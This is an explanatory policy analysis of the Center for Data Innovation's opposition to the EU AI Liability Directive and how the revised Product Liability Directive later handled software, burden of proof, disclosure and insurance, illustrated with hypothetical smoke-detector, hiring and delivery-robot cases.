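# The Center for Data Innovation's Opposition to the EU AI Liability Directive

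## 2021: the Center's first objections to new liability rules

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, has argued against European Union plans to make it easier to sue over harm from artificial intelligence. The plans came from the European Commission, the executive body that drafts EU laws. They led to two proposals: the AI Liability Directive, which never became law, and a revision of the EU's older law on defective products, which passed in 2024. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law.) The Center first set out its position in August 2021, when both proposals were still options on a list and the Commission was asking for comments.

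The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington nonprofit founded in 2006, and has staff in Washington, London and Brussels. The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* gives its mission as promoting policies that "maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". ITIF is more open about its leanings, calling innovation "almost always a force for good" and opposing policies that inhibit it. Corporations, charitable foundations and individuals fund the work. ITIF's *Our Supporters*, a recent donor list, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list doesn't give exact amounts or separate the Center's donors from the rest of ITIF's, and it dates from well after 2021. A grant record covering the time of the filing, the Hewlett Foundation's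 *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, lists $100,000 in general support over 24 months from November 2020. Several of the corporate donors could be defendants under stricter liability rules, though this doesn't determine whether the Center's arguments are right.

### Fault, defect and proof

Suppose a smart smoke detector fails to sound during a kitchen fire and the tenant is burned. Under fault-based liability, she has to show that someone breached a duty of care, for instance that the manufacturer shipped the detector's software without testing it. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove fault, but in product law she must still show that the detector had a defect, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

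The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact or lose on that point. The tenant bears it, so she loses if the judge is still unsure at the end of the trial whether the detector malfunctioned. Lawmakers can lighten her burden with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true once set conditions are met, unless the other side disproves it. For example, if the manufacturer cannot produce the detector's log for that night, the court might presume a defect. The manufacturer could still escape liability by showing that the tenant had taken out the battery. A full reversal of the burden goes further, because the manufacturer would have to prove that the detector was not defective even if it could produce the log.

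In 2021 the governing EU law was the Product Liability Directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). It makes producers strictly liable, but Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, what uses were foreseeable and when it went into circulation. The directive covers death, personal injury, and damage above 500 ECU (the euro's forerunner) to other property for private use. Producers can avoid liability by proving, among other defences, that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation, or that scientific and technical knowledge at that time could not have revealed it (the "development risk defence"). Claims lapse ten years after the producer put the product into circulation.

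The directive defines a product as any movable thing, plus electricity, and does not mention software. In 2018 the Commission set up an independent panel, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, uses smoke detectors as an example. According to the report, flawed wiring in a detector may be visible, but finding an error in its built-in software takes a careful analysis of the code and how well it suits the hardware. If the algorithm has also changed itself by learning from outside data, the analysis is even harder and more expensive, and the tenant has to decide whether to pay for it before she knows her chances.

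### Was there a gap in the law?

The European Commission published its options on 30 June 2021. Its *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021) sorted them into two groups. Options beginning with 1 would widen strict liability, and those beginning with 2 would make proof easier, either under the 1985 directive (2.1) or under the member states' own liability laws (2.2). The Center's reply came from its analyst Benjamin Mueller, whose announcement, *Feedback on adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence*, begins its case with the cost and availability of product insurance.

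Mueller opens the Center for Data Innovation's filing by arguing that the Commission had not shown the 1985 directive to be inadequate for products containing software, and that reform should wait until someone had clearly established the gaps.

There was some, though limited, evidence that claimants struggled to prove their cases. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) drew on a study that found 798 product liability claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016, from records that were probably incomplete. Claimants won about 60% of these claims. Among the rejected claims, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and 21% because the claimant could not prove the link between the defect and the damage. Lack of proof therefore accounted for 53% of rejections, or roughly a fifth of all claims. The figures exclude people who never sued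 because they saw that they could not prove their case.

But these were mostly claims about raw materials, medicines, vehicles and machinery. For new digital technology the study found only one case, from Bulgaria, in which someone sought about €800 for data lost on a faulty external hard disk but could not prove that the data had been on the disk before it failed. The Commission's staff admitted that any judgment of how the directive coped with such technology had to be "purely abstract" for now. Most member states, like Mueller, wanted robust evidence before any change. The weakness of Mueller's argument is that a shortage of cases does not show that the law works, since a law that makes software defects very expensive to prove would produce the same shortage.

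To argue that existing law is adequate, Mueller relies mainly on the 2019 report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. He quotes its finding that the harm from new digital technologies "can be compensated under existing laws on damages in contract and in tort". The quotation comes from page 16 of the report, but Mueller omits the word "traditional" without marking the cut. Two paragraphs later on the same page, the group adds that these regimes "may not always lead to satisfactory and adequate results". In a later chapter, it warns that relying on them may leave victims with too little compensation or none.

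A second problem is that the quotation concerns the member states' national laws on contracts and civil wrongs, but Mueller uses it to defend the 1985 directive. The experts were harsher about the directive, calling some of its key concepts "an inadequate match for the potential risks of emerging digital technologies".

The experts also recommended much of what the filing opposes. They said producers should be strictly liable for defects in both digital and physical products, including defects that arise later while the producer still controls updates, and should not be able to use the development risk defence. A missing log should trigger a rebuttable presumption against the party that should have kept it. Where proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or costly, the burden should shift to the producer, provided that the victim has proved the technology caused the harm. The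 experts kept the general rule that victims must prove causation and rejected any single solution for all technologies, which is broadly consistent with the Center's preference for targeted measures. They also thought that existing law gave victims "at least basic protection". But the filing alone would give readers the impression that the report endorsed the status quo, when many of the report's 34 findings concern how to change it.

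### Software as a product

Mueller next objects to extending the 1985 directive to intangible products and services. He argues that the directive exists to deal with physical damage from manufactured goods with discrete uses, and that it already covers software inside such goods. The change would be a major expansion, in his view, and companies unsure of their new liabilities would innovate less.

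The Center's objection conflates several issues that the Commission had kept separate. Option 1.a would have extended the directive to software and digital content only where they caused physical or material damage, preserving its link to physical harm. Option 1.b would have added losses such as privacy infringements. Neither option reclassified services as products, although option 1.c proposed strict liability for some providers of AI-based services.

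The existing law was less settled than the filing implies. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies called it questionable whether the law covered software at all, and described an ongoing dispute over whether built-in software, standalone software and downloaded updates should be treated the same. If the smoke detector left the factory in good order and a faulty update silenced it two years later, the producer could argue that the defect arose after the product went into circulation. Mueller does not discuss updates. He is right that courts take years to interpret new definitions and that companies dislike the wait. The experts argued that any chilling effect is stronger while liability stays "entirely unresolved", because a statute at least defines the risk and helps to make it insurable, but neither side offered measurements.

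### Reversing the burden of proof

The filing's strongest objection is to option 2.1.b, which would require a producer to prove that its product was not defective if damage occurred. Mueller argues that this would turn the present model "on its head", create a presumption that AI products are defective, and discourage the adoption of AI in Europe.

The Center's description of the option is fair up to a point, but the assumption would arise only after somebody had suffered damage. As the Commission worded it, the option applied to every kind of product, and AI-specific changes were in a separate option, 2.1.c. The 1985 directive also already puts some of the burden on producers through its defences.

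Other respondents wanted the reversal. The European consumer organisation BEUC cited the 53% figure in its *Inception Impact Assessment on Civil Liability* (2021) and argued that digital products had widened the gap between what producers know and what claimants can find out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, also backed 2.1.b in its *FLI Feedback on new EU rules for AI liability* (2021). The dispute is largely about who should lose when nobody can work out what happened. A manufacturer has the code and the test records, while the tenant has only a silent detector. But if the system is truly opaque, the manufacturer may understand the failure little better than she does. The expert group conceded something similar in a footnote on causation, saying that lawmakers usually shift the burden because they expect the victim to be unable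 to meet it, and that the defendant's task will typically be no easier. A full reversal could therefore make producers pay for accidents that their products did not cause. This is the best reason for the Center's alarm, though Mueller does not give it.

### The insurance argument

Mueller writes that insurers normally sort customers by risk and set premiums accordingly, but that the proposed reforms would make them base premiums on the Commission's view of how risky AI products are instead of the risks they observe. Premiums would rise, and consumers would pay through higher prices.

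The filing gives no evidence for its insurance claim. Its three footnotes cite the consultation page, the 1985 directive and the expert group's report, and none of them supports the claim. Mueller writes that "insurers stress" that the current market works properly, but he names no insurer and gives no premium or claims figures. His one concrete example, that insurers have coped with software in medical devices without new legislation, also has no source.

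The mechanism is doubtful as well. None of the options set a premium or told insurers how to grade a product. A reversed burden of proof would change the share of injuries that end in a payout, and insurers would price the new payouts much as they priced the old ones. The argument is stronger for the first years under a new rule, when insurers would have no past claims under that rule to rely on and might charge extra for the uncertainty, though for a new kind of AI product they would lack past claims under the old rule too.

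The Center had a point about the direction of the effect, and the European Commission partly agreed. The Commission expected more claims to succeed, which would shift costs from injured people to the liable parties through premiums or compensation, and it acknowledged that excessive rules might raise prices or hold back innovation. Some of this is how product liability is meant to work. When the Commission proposed the original directive, it reasoned that producers could include the cost of liability in their prices, so that all buyers would share a loss that would otherwise fall on one of them.

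Nobody had shown how large the effect would be. Respondents to the European Commission's 2018 evaluation said the cost of insuring against strict liability had been basically unchanged since 2000, even in sectors with new technology. BEUC recalled that the same fears about premiums had been raised about the directive in the 1980s and had not come true. Both observations concern the existing rules, so they are weak evidence about stricter ones. Slightly more relevant evidence comes from the five member states that had removed the development risk defence for some or all products, where claims per person were only marginally higher than elsewhere.

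### The three options the Center preferred

The Center did not reject every change. Mueller picked out three options as the least disruptive and costly on the list.

Option 2.1.a matters most because it would have changed the directive itself. It would have required producers to disclose technical information to the injured person and allowed courts to infer, in certain circumstances, that a product was defective or had caused the damage. The Commission's examples were a product that clearly malfunctions and a product from a series in which other items have already proved defective. The Center saw no "guilty until proven innocent" standard in this option and called it "a reasonable adjustment" that would strengthen claimants' access to evidence, hold producers accountable and encourage them to document development properly.

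In 2021 the Center accepted both compulsory disclosure and judicial inferences in the claimant's favour. In the smoke detector case, the tenant would get the technical file, and the detector's failure to sound in a room full of smoke might be enough for the court to infer a defect. Part of this was already law, because the EU's Court of Justice had held, in cases about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, that a product from a potentially defective series may count as defective without proof about the individual device. The disclosure duty was the larger step, since it would have given claimants across the EU a right that until then depended on national rules. Accepting it is also hard to reconcile with the filing's opening demand that reform wait for proof of a gap.

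Option 1.c.(i) was a nonbinding recommendation that member states align their strict liability rules for those who operate or use AI systems with a specific risk profile, such as systems that endanger the lives of the public, possibly with compulsory insurance. Mueller liked it because governments could work out with producers and insurers which uses deserved such treatment, and he gave autonomous vehicles as an example. The option is tough on operators in those cases because the injured person need only show that the damage came from the operator's sphere and doesn't have to prove a defect. Mueller is less convincing when he adds that strict liability only makes sense for products with a suitable risk profile, since the 1985 directive has always held makers of staplers and pacemakers alike strictly liable for defects. BEUC objected that victims have the same need for compensation whatever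 the system's risk category.

The third choice, 2.2.a, was another recommendation, for targeted changes to the burden of proof in national law. Mueller preferred it to "top-down" rules because it would let policy follow the evidence. But it could not make outcomes the same across the EU. Most continental courts traditionally require near certainty before they accept a disputed fact, while common law courts require only a probability above 50%. A tenant who can show a 60% chance that the software failed would win that point in one country and lose it in another. The Commission's binding alternatives included easing the burden of proof where a company had broken its duties under the EU's planned AI Act (2.2.b) and where the claimant would otherwise have to explain how an opaque system reached its output (2.2.c). The Center endorsed neither, and in 2022 the Commission chose binding rules on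 proof for the AI Liability Directive.

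## 2022 to 2024: the AI Liability Directive's rules on evidence and causation

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, published on 28 September 2022, would have left most liability law unchanged. National law would still have decided what counts as fault, what damage a court can compensate and how sure a judge must be before accepting a disputed fact. The proposal dealt only with proof in non-contractual, fault-based claims. Article 3 would have helped claimants obtain evidence, and Article 4 would have helped them with one difficult step in proving causation, but neither would have created a new ground for suing AI companies.

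Causation is difficult to prove in AI cases because the system's output comes between the fault and the injury. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the connection is plain. But if a company builds an AI system carelessly, a claimant may be able to prove that the company was careless and that the output harmed her, yet have no way to prove that the carelessness led to that output.

### Article 3: getting the evidence

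Suppose a 56-year-old woman applies for a job and the employer's screening software rejects her before anyone reads her application. The software's provider, the company that sells it under its own name, trained it mostly on the records of people under 40. The AI Act, still a draft in 2022, set quality standards for the training data of high-risk AI systems, including hiring software, and this provider neglected them. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) also used recruitment as an example of when victims would need help with evidence.

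Article 3 covered only high-risk systems. The AI Act would make companies document and log how these systems work, but it gave injured people no right to see the records. Under Article 3, the applicant could request them from the provider or the employer (the "user" in the draft). If the company refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing anyone. She would need enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. The proposal did not define plausibility, but proof that she met every listed requirement and was rejected at two in the morning, four minutes after applying, might be enough. One purpose of early disclosure was to prevent hopeless lawsuits, since the records might show that the provider had done nothing wrong.

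Once she had sued one company, she could seek records from another, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get them from the defendant. The court could order a company to preserve evidence as well as disclose it. It had to limit either order to what was necessary and proportionate, which for her might mean the parts of the training records that bear on age. It also had to consider trade secrets, and could restrict who read the documents or attended the hearings. The company had to be able to challenge the order.

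If a defendant disobeyed an order during the lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Here, the court would presume that the provider had neglected data quality, though the provider could try to prove otherwise. The presumption would not apply to a company that had only refused the applicant's private request, or to one that held the records but was not a defendant. The law firm Freshfields saw a potential conflict with EU privacy law, because companies would have to store enough data to avoid the presumption without storing more personal data than the law allows.

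### Article 4: presuming the missing link

Article 4 contained the presumption of causality. If the applicant met three conditions, the court would presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system to produce an output or fail to produce one.

The applicant would have to prove fault, unless the court already presumed it because the provider had disobeyed a disclosure order. For providers of high-risk systems, the only breaches that counted were of AI Act requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of systems that broke the rules. The breached duty also had to be directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. She would argue that data standards exist partly to prevent discrimination. A provider's failure to file a document with the authorities would not trigger the presumption of causation.

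The fault also had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the output. Software trained on data that included few older candidates could well score a 56-year-old badly, so the applicant has a good argument. Her argument would be weak if the only flaw in the data concerned applications in Portuguese and hers was in German.

For the remaining condition, she had to prove, without help from Article 4, that the output gave rise to the damage. If 300 people applied for the post, she might struggle to show that she would have got it. National law would decide whether she could claim for a lost chance or for the discrimination itself.

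| Question in the applicant's case | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|
| Did the provider neglect its data-quality duty? | The applicant, unless the provider disobeyed a disclosure order |
| Did the poor data lead to the rejection? | The court presumes so if it is reasonably likely; the provider can disprove it |
| Did the rejection cause her damage? | The applicant |

The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. For example, it might retrain the software on balanced data and show that her application still failed, or show that the software rejected her because she lacked a required licence.

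The provider could also stop the presumption from applying at all by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. The Commission hoped that this exception would encourage disclosure, since a provider that handed over good records could argue that she no longer needed the presumption. This puts the claimant in an awkward position, because obtaining better records under Article 3 weakens her claim to the presumption in Article 4.

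She could sue the employer instead if it had ignored the instructions for use or fed the software irrelevant data. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and Article 3 gave no right to disclosure. People using AI privately were mostly exempt from the presumption unless they had interfered with how the system operated.

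The most important limit for hiring cases was in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The directive would not cover damage that resulted from a human decision if the AI system had only supplied information or advice. If a recruiter had looked at an applicant's low score and then rejected her, the provider could argue that the directive did not apply. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI, but this is doubtful when the recruiter simply follows the score.

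In *AI Liability*, a brief for the Freiburg think tank cep, Kullas and Harta (2024) noted that people sometimes trust AI recommendations too much. They cited a December 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because it played a determining role in the bank's choice. They argued that, by the same reasoning, a provider could not escape the directive just by telling its customers to treat the output as advice. But the judgment was about data protection law, and courts would have had to settle the point case by case.

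### Did the proposal reverse the burden of proof?

The Center has no known statement on the 2022 proposal. Its known objections date from 2021 and mainly concern product liability, so they can be compared with the proposal but not presented as the Center's response to it.

The European Commission denied that the proposal reversed the burden of proof. It said it had avoided a reversal because greater liability risks might hamper innovation and reduce the uptake of AI, which is close to the Center's own reasoning. The denial is accurate for the claim as a whole, since the applicant still has to prove the damage and, usually, the fault. But once the applicant has met the conditions, the provider has to disprove the link between the fault and the output. The reversal that alarmed the Center in 2021 was much broader because it covered the defect itself.

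The proposal was closer to the option that the Center for Data Innovation had accepted, which combined disclosure by producers with inferences by courts. In some ways it was milder. Article 3 required disclosure only for high-risk systems, and only by court order after a request for evidence had been refused. Article 4 presumed causation only if there had been a breach of duty. But the proposal was tougher in other ways. Courts had to apply the presumption when its conditions were met, whereas the earlier option only allowed them to draw an inference. The proposal also covered companies that use AI, not just producers.

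The Center and the Commission disagreed most clearly over whether EU law should require member states to change their rules on proof. The Center had wanted only a recommendation. The Commission answered that governments rarely coordinate changes to private law unless EU law requires it. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), staff scored binding rules on proof 12 out of 15 for effectiveness and a recommendation with the same content 3. The scores are staff judgments rather than measurements, but the concern about uneven adoption across member states is reasonable.

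The Center's demand for evidence of a gap also had some merit in 2022. Commission staff acknowledged that no court cases yet showed the problems they wanted to solve, because most of the AI systems concerned were not on the market. They feared that member states would write conflicting rules without EU action, and cited national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned plans to clarify liability, though such mentions did not mean that laws would follow.

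The Commission also cited a 2020 survey in which companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability more often than any other external obstacle, at 43%. The finding could support either side. If companies feared unclear rules, the directive might have reassured them, but if they feared having to pay damages, making claims easier would have discouraged them further.

### Too hard on defendants, or too little for victims?

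The best support for the Center's side comes from cep's criticism of the exception for claimants who can prove the causal link themselves. The short version of cep's brief, *AI Liability*, objected that defendants would find this exception very difficult to invoke. A provider knows what records it has handed over, but it may not know what other evidence the claimant has or whether she can find an expert to read the records. Article 3 gave the provider no right to ask her. The brief concluded that without such a right the burden of proof "is not properly distributed", and added that the meaning of "sufficient" evidence and "reasonable" access was unclear.

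This is a good objection to one paragraph, but not to the directive as a whole, and a reciprocal right to disclosure might have resolved most of it. Kullas and Harta approved of the presumption and thought its main conditions balanced fairness to claimants against the risk of frivolous claims. They wanted a clearer definition of "excessively difficult" for systems that are not high-risk. They suggested considering whether to extend the disclosure rules to all AI systems, which would have taken the proposal further from the Center's position. They reported that some writers compared these rules with American pre-trial discovery, but pointed out that EU law already had similar duties in areas such as intellectual property.

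Other critics thought that the proposal did too little. BEUC had asked in 2021 for a full reversal of the burden of proof, which the Commission now declined to propose. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, pointed out that people have to know that an AI system has harmed them before they can claim. A rejected applicant may receive only a polite email. The directive would not have required anyone to tell her that software made the decision, and unless she found out and had some reason to suspect bias, she would never ask for the records.

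Ziosi and colleagues also argued that the draft moved the claimant's burden from proving fault to obtaining and understanding evidence. This slightly overstates how much the draft would help, because the claimant would normally have to do both. A court order might produce thousands of lines of data documentation, and the claimant would need an expert to find the breach in them before the presumption could help.

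Shrishak (2022) of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties welcomed the two liability proposals of September 2022 with reservations in *New liability rules on product and AI are encouraging but need improvement*, and cited discriminatory facial recognition as one example of harm already occurring. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank unconnected with cep, later called the directive overly cautious because it only supplemented national law. CEPS thought the Commission had overlooked generative AI and the problem of dividing responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

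In hiring cases, the second group has the stronger complaint. The applicant has to discover the harm, get past the exclusion for advice, make her claim plausible, find the breach and prove her loss. The presumption, which the provider can rebut, removes only one obstacle.

### What the Commission expected the rules to cost

The Commission's staff said they could not quantify most of the effects because the technology was new and there were few products or claims to study. They still published estimates, which are directly relevant to the Center's warnings about insurance and innovation.

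The largest figure is a gain of €500 million to €1.1 billion in the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. The European Commission took 5% of low and high estimates of the part of the market that suffered from unclear and divergent liability rules. The resulting range implies that this part was worth roughly €10 billion to €22 billion. The 5% came from a study by the consultancy Deloitte, which had assessed easier proof only in combination with strict liability for certain AI uses. Commission staff acknowledged the mismatch but argued that most of the gain would come from legal certainty and more uniform rules, which easier proof could deliver without strict liability.

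That argument is open to question. Ziosi and colleagues expected the directive to reduce fragmentation but not legal uncertainty. Kullas and Harta doubted that rules on evidence would help the internal market at all, because such rules affect companies' profits but not their production costs or ability to sell AI products across borders. Member states could also have kept rules more favourable to claimants, so companies would still have faced different laws in different countries.

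The Commission agreed with the Center that insurance premiums would rise, but expected a small increase of €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year across the EU. General liability premiums came to €42 billion in 2019. The Commission put the AI-related share of these premiums at €10.57 million to €32.21 million, and assumed that easier proof would raise that share by 15%. But 15% of those amounts is only about €1.6 million to €4.8 million. The published totals would require an increase of about 50%, or a base more than three times as large as the one stated. Either way, the total is tiny, mainly because so little insurance was then attributable to AI. A rise of 15% or 50% in AI-related premiums could matter more to a company whose business is AI.

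The consultation partly supports Mueller's unsourced remark in 2021 that insurers thought the market worked properly. The German Insurance Association told the Commission that voluntary insurance "works well" in providing liability cover. Insurers also repeatedly asked for time to collect data on AI claims, which was one reason for leaving strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the deadline for national laws. Commission staff accepted that premiums might be higher and less stable at first, but expected insurers to learn quickly from the data that AI systems produce. The Center had feared that consumer prices would rise, but Commission staff did not expect this.

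Experts consulted for the Deloitte study estimated that a victim would have to pay €4,149 more up front for technical expertise in a case involving AI than in one without it. The European Commission assumed that the directive would remove at least half of this extra cost, saving about €2,000 per case. The defendant's costs would rise by 10% to 80% of the saving, or about €200 to €1,600. A provider with its own engineers would be near the bottom of the range, and a small firm using software that it did not build would be near the top. The calculation leaves out new claims from people whom the old rules would have deterred from suing, and these claims would worry defendants and insurers most.

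The Commission's Joint Research Centre also modelled a single product, the robot vacuum cleaner, and estimated that making claims easier to prove would produce a total welfare gain of €30.11 million to €53.74 million. This figure includes benefits to consumers, sellers' profits and compensation for injured third parties. The estimate is more concrete than the market estimate, but vacuum cleaners are a poor guide to hiring software, where the damage may be a job that someone never got.

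### The 2024 redraft and the software proposal

When EU lawmakers settled the final AI Act in 2024, the liability proposal still referred to the definitions and article numbers of the Act's first draft. In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, a text updated to match the final Act. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the update also placed more responsibility on companies that deploy AI systems, such as the employer in the hiring case. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, worried that month that it might overlap with the new product liability rules, but he saw enough "loopholes" in those rules to continue.

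Parliament published its own complementary impact assessment on 19 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. The assessment proposed replacing the directive with a wider regulation on software liability. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so governments would have had less room to adapt the rules to their own law. Both the directly binding form and the wider coverage of software conflicted with the Center's 2021 position.

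Covington's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* reported that the study also recommended looking more closely at adding strict liability, and set out arguments for and against it. If lawmakers had added it for hiring software, the applicant might no longer have had to prove that the provider neglected its data. Meanwhile, the Council was still consulting governments about the directive's basic design. It asked them how claimants should be able to identify the person responsible and when courts should presume causation, and gave them until 11 October to reply.

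## 2022 to 2026: the revised Product Liability Directive brings in software

On 10 October 2024, the Council approved the revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed alongside the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Governments had until the next day to reply to the Council's questions about the AI Liability Directive. The revised law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces the 1985 law on defective products. It keeps strict liability and makes defects easier to prove. It also extends strict liability to software, a change the Center had opposed in 2021.

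The new rules apply to products that companies first put on the EU market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The original text accidentally left out products marketed on 9 December itself, because the new law covered products marketed after that date and the old law covered those marketed before it. In May 2026 an official correction, the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), closed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

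### Software, open source and damage

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Software is covered whether customers install it, download it or use it through the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer, as does the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act. A free app can also be a product if a company supplies it as part of its business.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book or the mere source code of a program. It also does not cover services as such. But a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component if the manufacturer controls the service.

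Free and open-source software is exempt when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts navigation code in a public repository is not liable for it, but a company that builds the code into its robots is liable if the code is defective. The exemption does not cover developers who charge for their software. It also does not cover those who take users' personal data in exchange, unless they use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

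Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. Personal injury now includes medically recognised psychological harm that affects the victim's general state of health. The €500 threshold for property damage is gone, and national law may no longer cap a company's total liability. In the Bulgarian hard disk case from the Commission's 2018 evaluation, the lost files would now count as damage, but the claimant would still have to prove that they had been on the disk.

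### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Suppose a manufacturer sells an AI-controlled delivery robot to a courier firm in 2027. In March 2028 the manufacturer sends out an update to the robot's obstacle-detection software. Two days later the robot drives into a pedestrian on the pavement and breaks her wrist.

She can sue the manufacturer and, if it is based outside the EU, the importer as well. If another company supplied faulty detection software for the robot, she can claim the full amount from either that company or the manufacturer. The courier firm is not liable under the directive merely for running the robot, so a claim against it would depend on national law.

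The pedestrian must prove her injury, a defect in the robot and the causal link between them. The robot is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. If the robot can keep learning, the court must consider how that affects its safety. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that it did not expect the behaviour its AI learned.

At first she may know only that the robot hit her. Once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, which could include the robot's logs and the test results for the update. The court can require the manufacturer to present this evidence in a form she can understand. As in the AI Liability Directive, disclosure must be proportionate and the court can protect trade secrets. But Freshfields'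 *Product Risks Today* (2024) warned that manufacturers might still have to hand over source code and training data.

The manufacturer can also request evidence from the pedestrian, such as medical records. The AI Liability Directive gave defendants no such right, as cep had complained. However, Article 9 gives the pedestrian no right to evidence before she sues, and it does not cover evidence held by third parties, such as the courier firm.

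Article 10 then gives her several ways to establish a defect or a causal link without full proof:

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer withholds evidence that it has to disclose | The robot was defective |
| She shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective |
| She shows that an obvious malfunction injured her in ordinary circumstances | The robot was defective |
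| She establishes a defect that typically causes this kind of injury | The defect caused her injury |
| Proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, but she shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these she has shown to be likely |

If she was standing still in daylight when the robot hit her, the court may well find an obvious malfunction. Her case is harder if she stepped backwards out of a doorway. The logs might show that the software misclassified her as a shadow, but not why. She would have to show that a defect was likely, but she would not have to explain how the AI works or prove that explaining it is difficult. To show a likely defect, she might present evidence that the robot had passed that doorway 400 times without trouble and began hitting people after the update. If the manufacturer withdrew the update the next day, that alone would not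 prove that the update was defective.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it might use sensor records to show that the robot had already stopped and that a passing cyclist pushed her into it. But under Article 11, it cannot escape liability by proving that the robot was safe when sold if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Freshfields thought this might effectively oblige companies to keep their products up to date, although the directive imposes no such duty. If the accident happened because the courier firm failed to install a safety update, the manufacturer could argue that installation was outside its control.

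The revised directive keeps the development risk defence. To use it, the manufacturer would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the robot was under its control. The court could also reduce the pedestrian's compensation if she was partly at fault, but not because a hacker had exploited a security flaw that made the robot defective.

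If the manufacturer had sold the robot in 2025, the 1985 rules would normally apply. But the revised directive treats a substantially modified product as new, so an update that changed the robot's purpose and made it more dangerous could bring it under the new law.

The rejected job applicant could not use this law for her hiring claim, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss counts as damage under it.

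### How the law compares with the Center's 2021 requests

The Center for Data Innovation lost on software. In its filing, Mueller had wanted to keep the directive focused on physical damage from manufactured goods, but the final law covers software sold on its own and adds data loss and psychological injury as types of damage. The result on services is mixed, since they stay outside the directive unless they work as part of a product. Privacy infringements, which one of the Commission's 2021 options would have covered, do not trigger liability.

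The Center's demand that reform wait for clear evidence of a gap also failed. EU lawmakers wrote that experience with the 1985 directive had shown that injured people struggled to gather evidence, especially as products became more complex. But they required the Commission to evaluate the new law by 9 December 2030, including its costs, benefits and the availability of product liability insurance, which may produce some evidence on the Center's insurance argument.

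The Center got much of what it wanted on the burden of proof. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, and the lawmakers said they were avoiding a reversal of that burden. The disclosure rules and presumptions also resemble option 2.1.a, which Mueller had called reasonable. The directive keeps both of that option's examples. Courts presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions, and they may find a product defective because others in the same series were.

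But the final rules are tougher than that option in some respects. Courts must presume a defect when the conditions are met, whereas the option only allowed them to infer one. The rule on excessive difficulty also lowers the standard of proof for complex technology, and lawmakers gave machine learning as an example. If courts apply this rule to most AI claims, claimants could normally have to show only that a defect is likely. This would still be milder than the full reversal that the Center opposed.

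The directive contains neither of the nonbinding recommendations that the Center had also preferred. It does not change governments' other liability laws, including any that would apply to the courier firm, but its product liability rules are binding, and governments may depart from them only where the directive allows it.

The Center has no known later comment on the directive, so its view of this outcome is unknown.

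### Too costly for software companies, or too weak for victims?

Bauer and Sisto (2023) argued against the Commission's 2022 proposal on economic grounds in *Increasing systemic legal risks in the EU*. They wrote for the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank separate from the Center. The study's summary lists no funder.

Bauer and Sisto used statistical models to compare indices of the legal risk that businesses perceive with the value that EU industries add to the economy. They found that legal uncertainty had a significant negative effect on this value, strongest in technology-intensive industries such as software and vehicles. They concluded that even a small rise in perceived risk would significantly reduce output in those industries.

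This finding is hard to apply to the directive. Bauer and Sisto acknowledged that their indices reflect a broad range of legal risks, so the results do not isolate the effect of product liability. Their forecast also assumes that the new rules increase uncertainty overall. The directive removes one source of uncertainty by settling whether software is a product, but it adds others, such as what counts as an excessive difficulty.

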